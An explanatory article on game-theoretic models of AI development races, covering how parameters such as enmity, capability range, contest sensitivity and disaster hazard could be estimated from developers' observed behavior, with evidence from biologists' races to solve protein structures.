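# Estimating the parameters of AI race models from observed behavior

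## What AI race models are and which numbers they need

An AI race model is a mathematical description of several developers competing to be the first to build a powerful AI, where each can go faster by accepting a higher risk of disaster. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or states. Researchers use these models to ask how much competition reduces safety, and whether fewer competitors, less hostility or better information would help. The answers are formulas, which need numbers before they can predict anything. So far, modellers have mostly assumed these numbers. Spending, hiring, pay, release dates, public statements, surveys and experiments might supply better ones, provided it is clear which number each kind of evidence bears on.

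AI race models use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, players are usually assumed to maximize expected utility, which means they multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. For example, if a developer values success at 1 and disaster at 0, an option with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of disaster has an expected utility of 0.8. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, even though the outcome may be bad for everyone.

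In an AI race, safety work takes time, money and computing power that a developer could spend on trying to finish first. A disaster would hurt all the competitors, but most of the rewards would go to whoever finishes first. The simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma in which two developers each decide whether to race or go carefully. Racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this model as central to the case for racing and disputes it, arguing that racing has larger downsides and a smaller upside than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. The disagreement is about payoffs, so game theory alone can't settle it.

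### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposes a model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams race to build AI. Each team has a capability c, a single number for how fast it could progress with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that this AI works without disaster equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions. For example, a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

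A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At e = 0.4, it regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*), and at e = 1, it regards losing as equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

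"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because a company with no ill will toward its competitors still has a high e if coming second would leave it with nothing. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, which works in the model by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If firms care about the causes they give to as much as about their own profits, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity.

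The size of the prize in dollars is not a parameter either. A team's own success is always worth 1 and disaster 0, so a team that values winning at a trillion dollars behaves exactly like one that values it at a billion, as long as both value a rival's success at the same fraction of their own.

The last parameter is the capability range µ. The model draws each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most one point, which rarely lets a weak team overtake a strong one if µ is 10. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how far each team cuts its precautions.

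What the teams do depends on what they know. Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them face the same problem, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the gain is εes/µ. Against that, the team runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the equilibrium:

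s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, the same kind of balancing gives:

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Here weak teams take the largest risks, but the strongest team still wins. A dangerous outcome therefore requires even the strongest team to be weak, which is rare when µ is large.

If every team knows every capability, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Standing aside is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and any more safety than that would tempt the runner-up to overtake. So the leader chooses:

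s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5. With no information, every team chooses a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 3) = 0.67, the best team wins, and the chance of disaster is 33%. With private information, each team divides its capability by 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the teams choose 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The best team wins again, and the chance of disaster is 55%. With public information, the best team leads the second by 0.2, so it chooses 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

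Those figures belong to one particular draw of capabilities. Averaging over all possible draws, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Same, but e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Same as first row, but µ = 2 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
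| Same as first row, but five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest under ignorance in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The bigger problem for anyone hoping to use the model is how much the risk varies with µ. Doubling µ from 1 to 2 takes the risk in the first column from one in three to zero. Nobody publishes values for µ, and an analyst who can't distinguish 1 from 2 can't tell whether there is any risk.

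Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model is simplified. All teams share one level of enmity and go straight to the equilibrium, whereas in practice, they suggest, each team might repeatedly cut its safety a little in response to the others. They thought the no-information case was close to AI research in 2013, because organizations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it. Developers that can compare their released models with everyone else's are probably closer to the public-information case now.

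### A race in rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divided the race into W rounds of development. In each round, a safe player gives up some payoff to take precautions and advances one step. An unsafe player gives up none and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. Every round brings a small benefit from interim products, and the first player to finish gets a much larger final benefit, which is split in a tie. A player that ignores safety throughout loses everything with probability p, and one that ignores it half the time loses everything with probability p/2. Others also have some chance of discovering unsafe play, in which case the player loses its benefit for that round.

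Han and colleagues simulate a population playing this game to see which behavior spreads. The players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium.

When the race is short and the final benefit is much larger than the interim ones, two thresholds describe the result. Two safe players split the final benefit after W rounds, while two unsafe players split it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe when (1 − p)v < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. For safe play to spread, it must earn more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against that opponent, a safe player gets half the final benefit or nothing, while an unsafe player gets all or half of it, v times as fast but with the same risk of losing it. Safe play therefore earns more only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

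If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone in the race, and players choose it. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. Above 78%, players choose safety without a regulator. If cutting corners triples the speed, the thresholds rise to 67% and 89%. The case for regulation therefore depends on how much speed players gain and how much risk they take by cutting corners. Han and colleagues had no data on either, and they gave the lack of accessible data about the AI race as a reason for building a model.

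The length of the race matters just as much. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game and assumes a final benefit of 10,000, an interim benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, values of v from 1 to 5, and either 100 rounds or a million. The final benefit averages 100 per round over 100 rounds, far more than the interim 4, but only 0.01 per round over a million, where it hardly matters to the players. Han and colleagues find that the policy advice can then reverse, because players in a long race with a low risk of disaster are too cautious for the common good, and a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

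Unlike in the Armstrong model, a disaster in the basic Han game ruins only the player that ignored safety. Han and colleagues report the same results when all the competitors share the damage.

### Races as contests

In the Armstrong model a tiny advantage in score wins for certain. Economists usually soften this with a contest success function, which Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defines as a rule giving each player's probability of winning as a function of everybody's efforts. Two forms are common, and Corchón and Dahm (2008), in *Foundations for Contest Success Functions*, set out both. The older one, from Gordon Tullock in 1980, uses the ratio of efforts. If x₁ is the first player's effort and m measures how strongly effort counts, its chance of winning is:

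p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

The other is the logit form, which Hirshleifer proposed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* in 1989 and which depends on the difference between efforts. The choice of form changes what an analyst should look for in the data. Under the ratio form with m = 1, a lab that spends $20 billion against a rival's $10 billion has odds of two to one, and so does a lab that spends $2 billion against $1 billion. Under the logit form, the lab spending $20 billion has far better odds than the lab spending $2 billion, because its lead over its rival is ten times as large.

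Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the logit form with arrival dates in place of efforts. If T₁ is the month in which the first lab arrives, its chance of winning is:

p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + … + e^(−κTₙ))

The contest sensitivity, κ, determines how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. At κ = 0 the winner is random regardless of speed, and as κ grows the first lab to arrive becomes almost certain to win. At κ = 0.075, the value that makes Gan's model reproduce an assumed pace of development, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. In a three-way race, that raises the leader's chance of winning from one third to 55%.

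Gan also divides the stakes into a prize Π, which only the winner gets, and a base stake B, which each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, provided there is no catastrophe. The prize share π = Π/(Π + nB) is the fraction of the industry's total value that the labs compete for. With three labs and a prize three times the base stake, π is one half. A losing lab gets B where the winner gets Π + B, so its enmity on the Armstrong model's scale is Π/(Π + B), or 0.75 in this example, from commercial motives alone.

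*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) replaces the leader's certain win in the Armstrong model with a logit contest. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead produces a large advantage. When decisiveness is low, letting rivals see each other's capabilities can be safer than keeping them private, because some rivals discover that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worth it. A recommendation about secrecy therefore depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI.

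Some recent models need different numbers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, the firms shift them toward speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If that is right, a company's decision to race is poor evidence that it expects the race to end well.

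In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of catastrophe falls on every player and cancels out of the equilibrium conditions, so the players race however large that cost is. In a model like this, knowing how bad developers think a catastrophe would be doesn't help an analyst predict their behavior.

### Facts, preferences and beliefs

A developer acts on the lead it thinks it has and the risk it thinks it is running, and either belief can be wrong. In the example with three teams, suppose the top two both put the lead at 0.1 when it is really 0.2. The leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, though nobody's capability has changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Manhattan Project put development ahead of caution partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got with nuclear weapons. In RAND's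 model of a race between states, the choice to accelerate likewise depends on the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks.

Some parameters therefore need measuring twice. An analyst needs developers' beliefs to predict what they will do, and also the true values to predict what will happen to everyone else, because a team may think its safety level is 0.9 when it is 0.5. Enmity is an exception because it is a preference and has no outside fact to match, although its commercial part depends on beliefs about what coming second would pay. Behavior alone may also fail to separate the parameters. For example, µ and e enter the no-information formula only as the ratio µ/e.

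| Parameter | Role in the models | Observable that might reveal it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors, n | More rivals usually mean less safety | Count of developers near the frontier | Fact about the industry |
| Capability range, µ | How far skill outweighs cutting corners | Spread of capability among developers, compared with the time that safety work takes | Fact about the technology, and a belief when teams choose |
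| Lead, Δ | Sets the leader's safety when capabilities are public | Gaps in release dates and test scores | Fact, but developers act on their estimate of it |
| Enmity, e | How much worse a rival's success is than one's own | Public statements, surveys, willingness to merge or share work | Preference, partly resting on beliefs about the payoff to losers |
| Prize Π, base stake B and prize share π | How much is at stake in winning as opposed to surviving | Spending, company valuations, pay | Belief about a future market |
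| Perceived chance of winning, p₁ | Weights the prize in each developer's decision | Forecasts, statements, investment | Belief |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | How much a month's head start improves the odds | Market shares after earlier product launches | Fact about the technology and its market, and a belief when labs choose |
| Disaster probability, 1 − s or p | The cost of going faster | Surveys and statements for the belief; accident records, weakly, for the fact | Fact about the technology that nobody knows, so a belief in practice |
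| Speed gained by unsafe play, v | The reward for cutting corners | Time spent on safety testing, experiments on development with and without it | Fact about the technology |
| Rounds to the finish, W | Whether the final benefit or interim income drives choices | Forecasts of arrival dates | Belief about the technology |

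## Why observed choices do not fix the parameters on their own

An analyst can't directly observe a developer's enmity or its private estimate of the risk of disaster, so they have to infer both from what developers do. This works only if exactly one set of parameter values fits the observable data, a condition economists call identification. If several sets fit equally well, more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them, because they will all fit the new data too.

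Suppose five teams are racing in the no-information version of the Armstrong model, and an analyst learns that each has chosen a safety level of 0.6. The formula s = µ/(en) becomes 0.6 = µ/(5e), so µ/e = 3, and the analyst can learn only that ratio. Skill might matter moderately and the teams might mind losing moderately (µ = 1.5, e = 0.5), or skill might matter a great deal and the teams might think losing is as bad as a disaster (µ = 3, e = 1). Another ten years of observation would not distinguish these cases, because the teams would choose 0.6 in both.

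How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict:

| Change | Predicted safety if µ = 1.5, e = 0.5 | Predicted safety if µ = 3, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One team leaves the race | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Enmity falls by a fifth | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Enmity falls by 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Capability range rises by 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The predictions agree when they depend only on the ratio µ/e. The profit-sharing pledge that Bova and colleagues study reduces enmity by a fraction of its value, so an analyst could predict its effect without knowing e. A government guarantee that losers will receive something worth a fifth of a win would instead lower enmity by a fixed 0.2, so its effect depends on e itself. The guarantee would eliminate the risk of disaster in the first case and leave it at 25% in the second.

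More realistic models have the same problem. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) study people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few options. They note that the data determine a single answer to only a narrow set of "what if" questions. The problem is worse in games, according to Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017) in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*. If a policy changes one firm's payoffs, that firm behaves differently and its rivals respond, and the size of their response depends on payoffs that the analyst couldn't recover.

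The five-team example also makes estimation easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the analyst can observe safety levels. A safety level is a probability, which nobody can observe directly in a race that is run once.

### What the teams know

An analyst can learn more from the same behavior under a different assumption about information. Suppose each of the five teams knows its own capability, and the analyst knows it too. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. The private-information formula, s = x/(en − e + 1), becomes 0.5 = 1/(4e + 1), so e = 0.25. The capability range no longer appears in the formula, so only one level of enmity fits the team's choice.

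Armstrong and colleagues define a team's score as capability minus safety, c − s, so both must be in the same units, with one unit of capability worth as much as dropping all precautions. But real measures of capability come in test scores, months of lead or dollars of computing power. To convert months into the model's units, an analyst would have to know how many months a developer could save by abandoning safety altogether.

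Mistakes in the conversion can greatly change the estimate of e. The same equation gives e = 0 if the team's capability is really 0.5, e = 0.5 if it is 1.5, and e = 0.75 if it is 2. An analyst whose capability estimate might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction can't distinguish a team that doesn't care who wins from one that cares a lot.

The analyst also has to guess what the teams know. For example, a leader might have a capability of 1, a lead (Δ) of 0.2 over the runner-up and a safety level (s) of 0.5. If teams know only their own capabilities (private information), e = 0.25 as before. If they know everybody's (public information), s = Δ/e gives e = 0.4. If they know nothing, the analyst learns only that µ/e = 2.5. If the weakest of the five teams then drops out, the leader's predicted safety is 0.57 with private information, 0.50 with public information and 0.63 with none.

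*Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (Koh, 2022) gives a method that avoids guessing what players know. The analyst specifies only the minimum that players observe, then finds all the parameter values that could fit their choices if they knew that much or more. The drawback is that the answer is a set of values, which may be wide.

### Beliefs and preferences

A choice made under uncertainty depends on what someone wants and what they expect, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many proposers offer half, which experimental economists had taken as evidence that people like fairness.

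Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the three have different beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. When dividing $100, the selfish proposers offer $25, $50 and $50, and the fair-minded ones offer $50, $50 and $67. Two proposers from each group offer $50, so an experimenter who sees that offer can't tell whether the proposer is fair-minded or selfish and afraid of rejection.

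A similar example works in the Armstrong model. Suppose the analyst knows that µ = 3. The five-team case then gives e = 1, assuming the teams know how dangerous it is to cut corners. Suppose instead they think each cut in safety adds only half as much risk as it does. At a true safety level of 0.6, they put the chance of disaster at 20% when it is really 40%. Balancing the expected gain and loss from a small cut in safety, as before, gives 0.8e/3 = 0.5/5, so e = 0.375.

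A safety level of 0.6 could come from teams that see the risk accurately and hate losing, or from teams that underestimate the risk and mind losing much less. Convincing evidence about the true risk would raise the second group's safety level to 1 but leave the first group's unchanged. A government deciding whether to fund research on how dangerous AI systems are would want to know which group it was dealing with, but it can't learn this from the teams' behavior.

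Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that decision makers know the true probabilities. Manski finds the assumption implausible in most settings. For example, young people deciding whether to go to college face the same problem as labor economists estimating the returns to education, and labor economists disagree. He also shows that if students ignore their own ability when they estimate their future earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that AI developers know the true risk of catastrophe could wrongly conclude that they don't care about catastrophe. Rational expectations are even harder to defend here, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

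Developers can also have mistaken beliefs about what their rivals will do. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) study games with such beliefs in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*. Their method needs a variable that affects one firm's profits but not its rival's. The rival should respond to this variable only because it expects the first firm to act differently, so comparing the rival's response with what the first firm actually does tests the rival's beliefs.

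A study of McDonald's and Burger King opening restaurants in Britain found that Burger King's beliefs were biased. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) reports that assuming correct beliefs in that study made competition appear to matter much less than it did. According to the survey, biased beliefs are most likely in new markets and after changes in regulation, and frontier AI is a new market whose regulation is changing.

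### Patience

Races take years, so a developer's choices also depend on how much it cares about the future. Economists describe this with a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received one period later. Suppose an analyst works out that releasing a model now is worth $10 billion more to a developer than waiting. The release might bring in $10 billion this year, and the developer might ignore everything after that. Or it might bring in $1 billion this year and $10 billion next year, and the developer might have a discount factor of 0.9. A tax on next year's profits would change the developer's calculation in the second case but not in the first.

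Observed choices show how much better one option is than another overall, but not how much of the difference comes from the present and how much from the future. Without further restrictions, a model can fit the data equally well with any discount factor between 0 and 1, as Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analyze this problem in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, building on a 1994 result by John Rust.

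One solution is to find a variable that affects future payoffs but not present ones. A textbook is equally useful this semester whatever its resale price will be next year, so students who respond to the expected resale price must be looking ahead. Chevalier and Goolsbee found strong evidence that students do look ahead. Even with such a variable, more than one discount factor may fit the observed choices.

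Economists tend to assume that large firms have a discount factor close to what interest rates imply. That is a reasonable starting assumption for Google, but less obviously right for a startup whose leaders expect one event to determine most of its value.

### When racing and restraint are both equilibria

Even an analyst who knew every parameter might not be able to predict behavior, because one set of parameters can allow more than one equilibrium. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

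Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, if the firms start level with each other and with safety research, they advance only as fast as safety research does, and a firm with a lead may wait for its rival to catch up. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it actually has. Racing is an equilibrium when λ is at most (1 − g)α, and pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Since β is positive, the two ranges overlap.

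In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The two thresholds are 1 and 0.5, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. At a discount rate of 3, firms that start level each get a total of 0.40 times their initial rate of profit by pacing and 0.345 times by racing. Both would rather pace, but neither can make that happen alone. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

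An analyst who sees both firms racing, and knows α, β and g, learns only that λ is no higher than 1. The same behavior is consistent with two cases that call for different policies. If λ is below 0.5, permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium, and getting it would require something like regulation to change the firms' payoffs. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, pacing can sustain itself once each firm expects it from the other, so a credible agreement might be enough.

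The discount rate r makes the parameters harder to infer from observed choices. When the hazard λ is constant, a race is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), so its value depends on r and λ only through their sum. A discount rate of 3 with a hazard of 0.9 gives the same value as a discount rate of 3.6 with a hazard of 0.3. But the thresholds for pacing depend on λ and not on r, and pacing is possible only in the first case.

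Multiple equilibria also make changes in behavior hard to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace frontier development, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. If developers do slow down, they may now think the risk is higher, or they may simply now expect each other to slow down.

Economists who study many separate markets can look for signs that those markets are in different equilibria. If they all share one equilibrium, one firm's choice should be unrelated to its rival's among markets that look alike. A correlation suggests more than one equilibrium, provided the firms aren't reacting to something the analyst can't see. De Paula and Tang turned this into a formal test. Frontier AI is a single world market, so there are no similar markets to compare it with.

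### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe. Manski argues for collecting expectations as numerical probabilities and combining them with data on choices. Economists have increasingly done this since the early 1990s for events such as losing a job. In the example with µ = 3, one survey question about the chance of disaster would determine a team's enmity. Teams that answer 40% have an enmity of 1, and teams that answer 20% have an enmity of 0.375. Where people are unsure, Manski suggests letting them give a range. People in the AI industry state such probabilities unusually often, although developers may have reasons to overstate or understate them.

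Another remedy is a shock that changes one parameter and leaves the others alone. In the original five-team case, suppose enmity (e) falls by 0.2 for some outside reason and the teams' safety level rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Only an initial e of 1 and a µ of 3 fit both observations. If safety rises to 1 instead, e was initially 0.5 or less. The shock has to change the right parameter. If a team leaves the race, safety rises to 0.75 for every pair of µ and e that fits the original 0.6, so the analyst still can't tell which pair is correct.

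Many shocks hit the AI industry, but few change only one thing. Chip export restrictions slow developers in the targeted country, but may also reduce the number of serious competitors and make the remaining ones more hostile. A surprisingly good model from a rival changes a developer's estimate of its lead, and perhaps also of how close the finish is. Events that affect a single developer, such as a delayed data center, would be the most useful because they could reveal what its rivals expect it to do.

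In other industries, economists usually make progress by repeatedly observing many competitors, with data that may cover hundreds or thousands of local markets. How much the observations differ matters more than how many there are. Liu and Lin (2026) point out in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that a firm's choices reveal only its payoffs averaged over what its rivals might do. If the rivals always behave the same way, a firm that cares what they do can make the same choices as one that doesn't.

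Liu and Lin calculate how many different patterns of rival behavior an analyst needs to see. With M possible market states and B possible combinations of rival actions, the number is (MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up. With two states and one rival that either races or holds back, the analyst needs three patterns. With ten states and four such rivals, B is 16 and the analyst needs 18. If a firm cares only about how many of its rivals race, B falls to five and the analyst needs six. The firm's own payoffs must stay the same across all these patterns, which is a demanding assumption in an industry changing as fast as AI.

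Data can contain enough patterns to meet the mathematical condition and still be almost useless in practice, as when a rival races with probability 0.500 in one setting, 0.501 in another and 0.502 in a third. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Lin checked data on American Airlines and Southwest covering 241 US routes, and found Southwest active in 95.4% of the observations. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of behavior in the data. They estimate that narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much information. A handful of AI developers that nearly always race would be harder to learn from than the airlines.

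Other industries with a single world market, such as microprocessors and hard drives, have the same shortage of cases. Economists have still estimated models of them, partly by using outside information on costs and demand. Aguirregabiria has also examined how such information can help identify firms' beliefs. The prices buyers pay for whole companies can also reveal what owners think a place in the market is worth. The AI industry offers this kind of evidence, because developers regularly sell shares to investors and some publish accounts.

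The last option is to settle for bounds on the values that fit the observed choices. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate bounds for predictions as well as parameters, and how modest additional assumptions narrow them. In the five-team case, the analyst knows that µ/e = 3 and that enmity is at most 1. A policy that lowers enmity by 0.2 must therefore raise safety from 0.6 to between 0.75 and 1. If a survey of developers then showed that enmity was at least 0.8, the range would narrow to between 0.75 and 0.80, and the chance of disaster after the policy would be 20% to 25%. The AI industry has so few developers and so few clean shocks that ranges narrowed by surveys and financial data are probably the best estimates available for now.

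## Races outside AI whose parameters have been measured

Economists have estimated race parameters in a few fields where competitors leave good records. The best evidence comes from biologists' races to work out the shapes of proteins, because a public archive shows who was working on what, who finished first and how good the work was. The data on computer chips, disk drives, drugs and international crises are thinner, so researchers have relied more on models.

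### What first place is worth to a biologist

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Structural biologists usually find the shape by growing crystals of the protein and firing x-rays at them, which can take months or years. Journals generally require them to upload the result to the Protein Data Bank, an archive of more than 150,000 structures, before publication. The archive keeps the upload secret until the paper comes out, or for a year if it never does.

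Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified races by finding cases where two teams had each uploaded nearly the same protein before either result became public. Both teams had finished the work, and neither could have copied the other. Hill and Stein counted the team whose result became public first as the winner. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the total. In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University uploaded the same enzyme complex a week apart, and Irvine's result became public two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

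Comparing winners with losers measures the value of winning only if luck decided who won, and it mostly did. Teams from the top 50 universities made up 28% of winners and 22% of losers, but the teams' track records predicted only about 6% more citations for the winners. After adjusting for such differences, Hill and Stein estimate that losing reduced a project's citations over five years by 21%, compared with about 25% before the adjustment. Losing also made a project 20% less likely to be published in a top-ten journal, but only 3% less likely to be published at all.

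The losing paper received about 44% of the citations that the two papers earned between them, whereas theoretical models of such races have often assumed that the winner takes everything. On the Armstrong model's scale, if citations are the whole payoff and a paper that nobody cites is worth 0, coming second is worth 0.79 and enmity (e) is 0.21. With two teams, the prize share (π) is 0.21/(0.21 + 2 × 0.79), or about 12%. These figures probably understate the stakes, because losing also reduced citations to the scientists' other work over the next five years, by 20% overall and by 34% for scientists early in their careers.

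The prize also varied with the margin of victory and the labs' reputations. Losers whose results came out within about a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those that took eight months lost about half. Some of that gap may reflect weaker projects taking longer, but the usual assumption in AI race models, that the winner gets the same prize however narrow the victory, would still be a poor one here. A well-known lab that beat a lesser-known one got 65% of the citations, while a lesser-known lab that beat a well-known one got 46%, less than the lab it had beaten.

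A race can continue after somebody wins. Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 projects whose teams had collected their x-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's result came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after uploading. They tended to add more proteins to the paper and write more about what the protein does, and they often used the winner's structure to help solve their own. The gap in citations was 28%, only moderately larger than for teams that had no time to adapt.

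### What biologists think first place is worth

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and to say how likely a rival was to publish first and what would happen if a rival did so in *Science*. They compared the 822 responses with all the races in the archive, and with a subset that more closely matched the question, in which one of the papers appeared in a leading journal and the loser learned early that it had been beaten.

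| | Scientists' average answer | All data | Closest match to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the share of citations that a scientist should expect to lose to rivals. This share is about 16% using the survey answers and about 1% using the closest matching data. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they’re probably not."

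The comparison may exaggerate the error. Only 9% of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and those most worried about rivals may have been the most willing to answer. Scientists may also feel beaten by papers that overlap with theirs in ways the archive doesn't capture. Still, the gap is large enough to change a model's predictions substantially. In the no-information version of the Armstrong model, s = µ/(en), so replacing the measured e of 0.21 with the believed value of 0.59 cuts the predicted safety level by almost two thirds. If competitors in a field with thousands of past results can be this wrong about the prize, AI developers could easily be wrong about theirs.

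### What hurrying does to quality

The same archive also shows that scientists give up some quality to finish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts with a model in which a scientist chooses how long to work on a project. Her expected payoff is the project's potential multiplied by the quality of her work and her expected share of the credit, discounted for the time it takes. Working longer improves quality but makes it more likely that a rival will publish first. Projects with more potential attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects more and do lower-quality work on them.

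Testing this requires a measure of quality that is separate from importance, and few fields have one. The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks several such measures, including how detailed the x-ray data are and how well the proposed shape fits them, so scientists can't inflate their scores. To measure potential, Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from what was known before anyone worked out its shape, such as its species, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citations, but they rank the proteins well enough to compare groups.

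The sample in the 2024 working paper contains 20,435 proteins, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from a base of 6%. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

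The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the protein, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on about 20% of their structures, compared with over 80% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to fear losing a race. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the quality of their structures should have fallen as steeply with potential as it did for other scientists.

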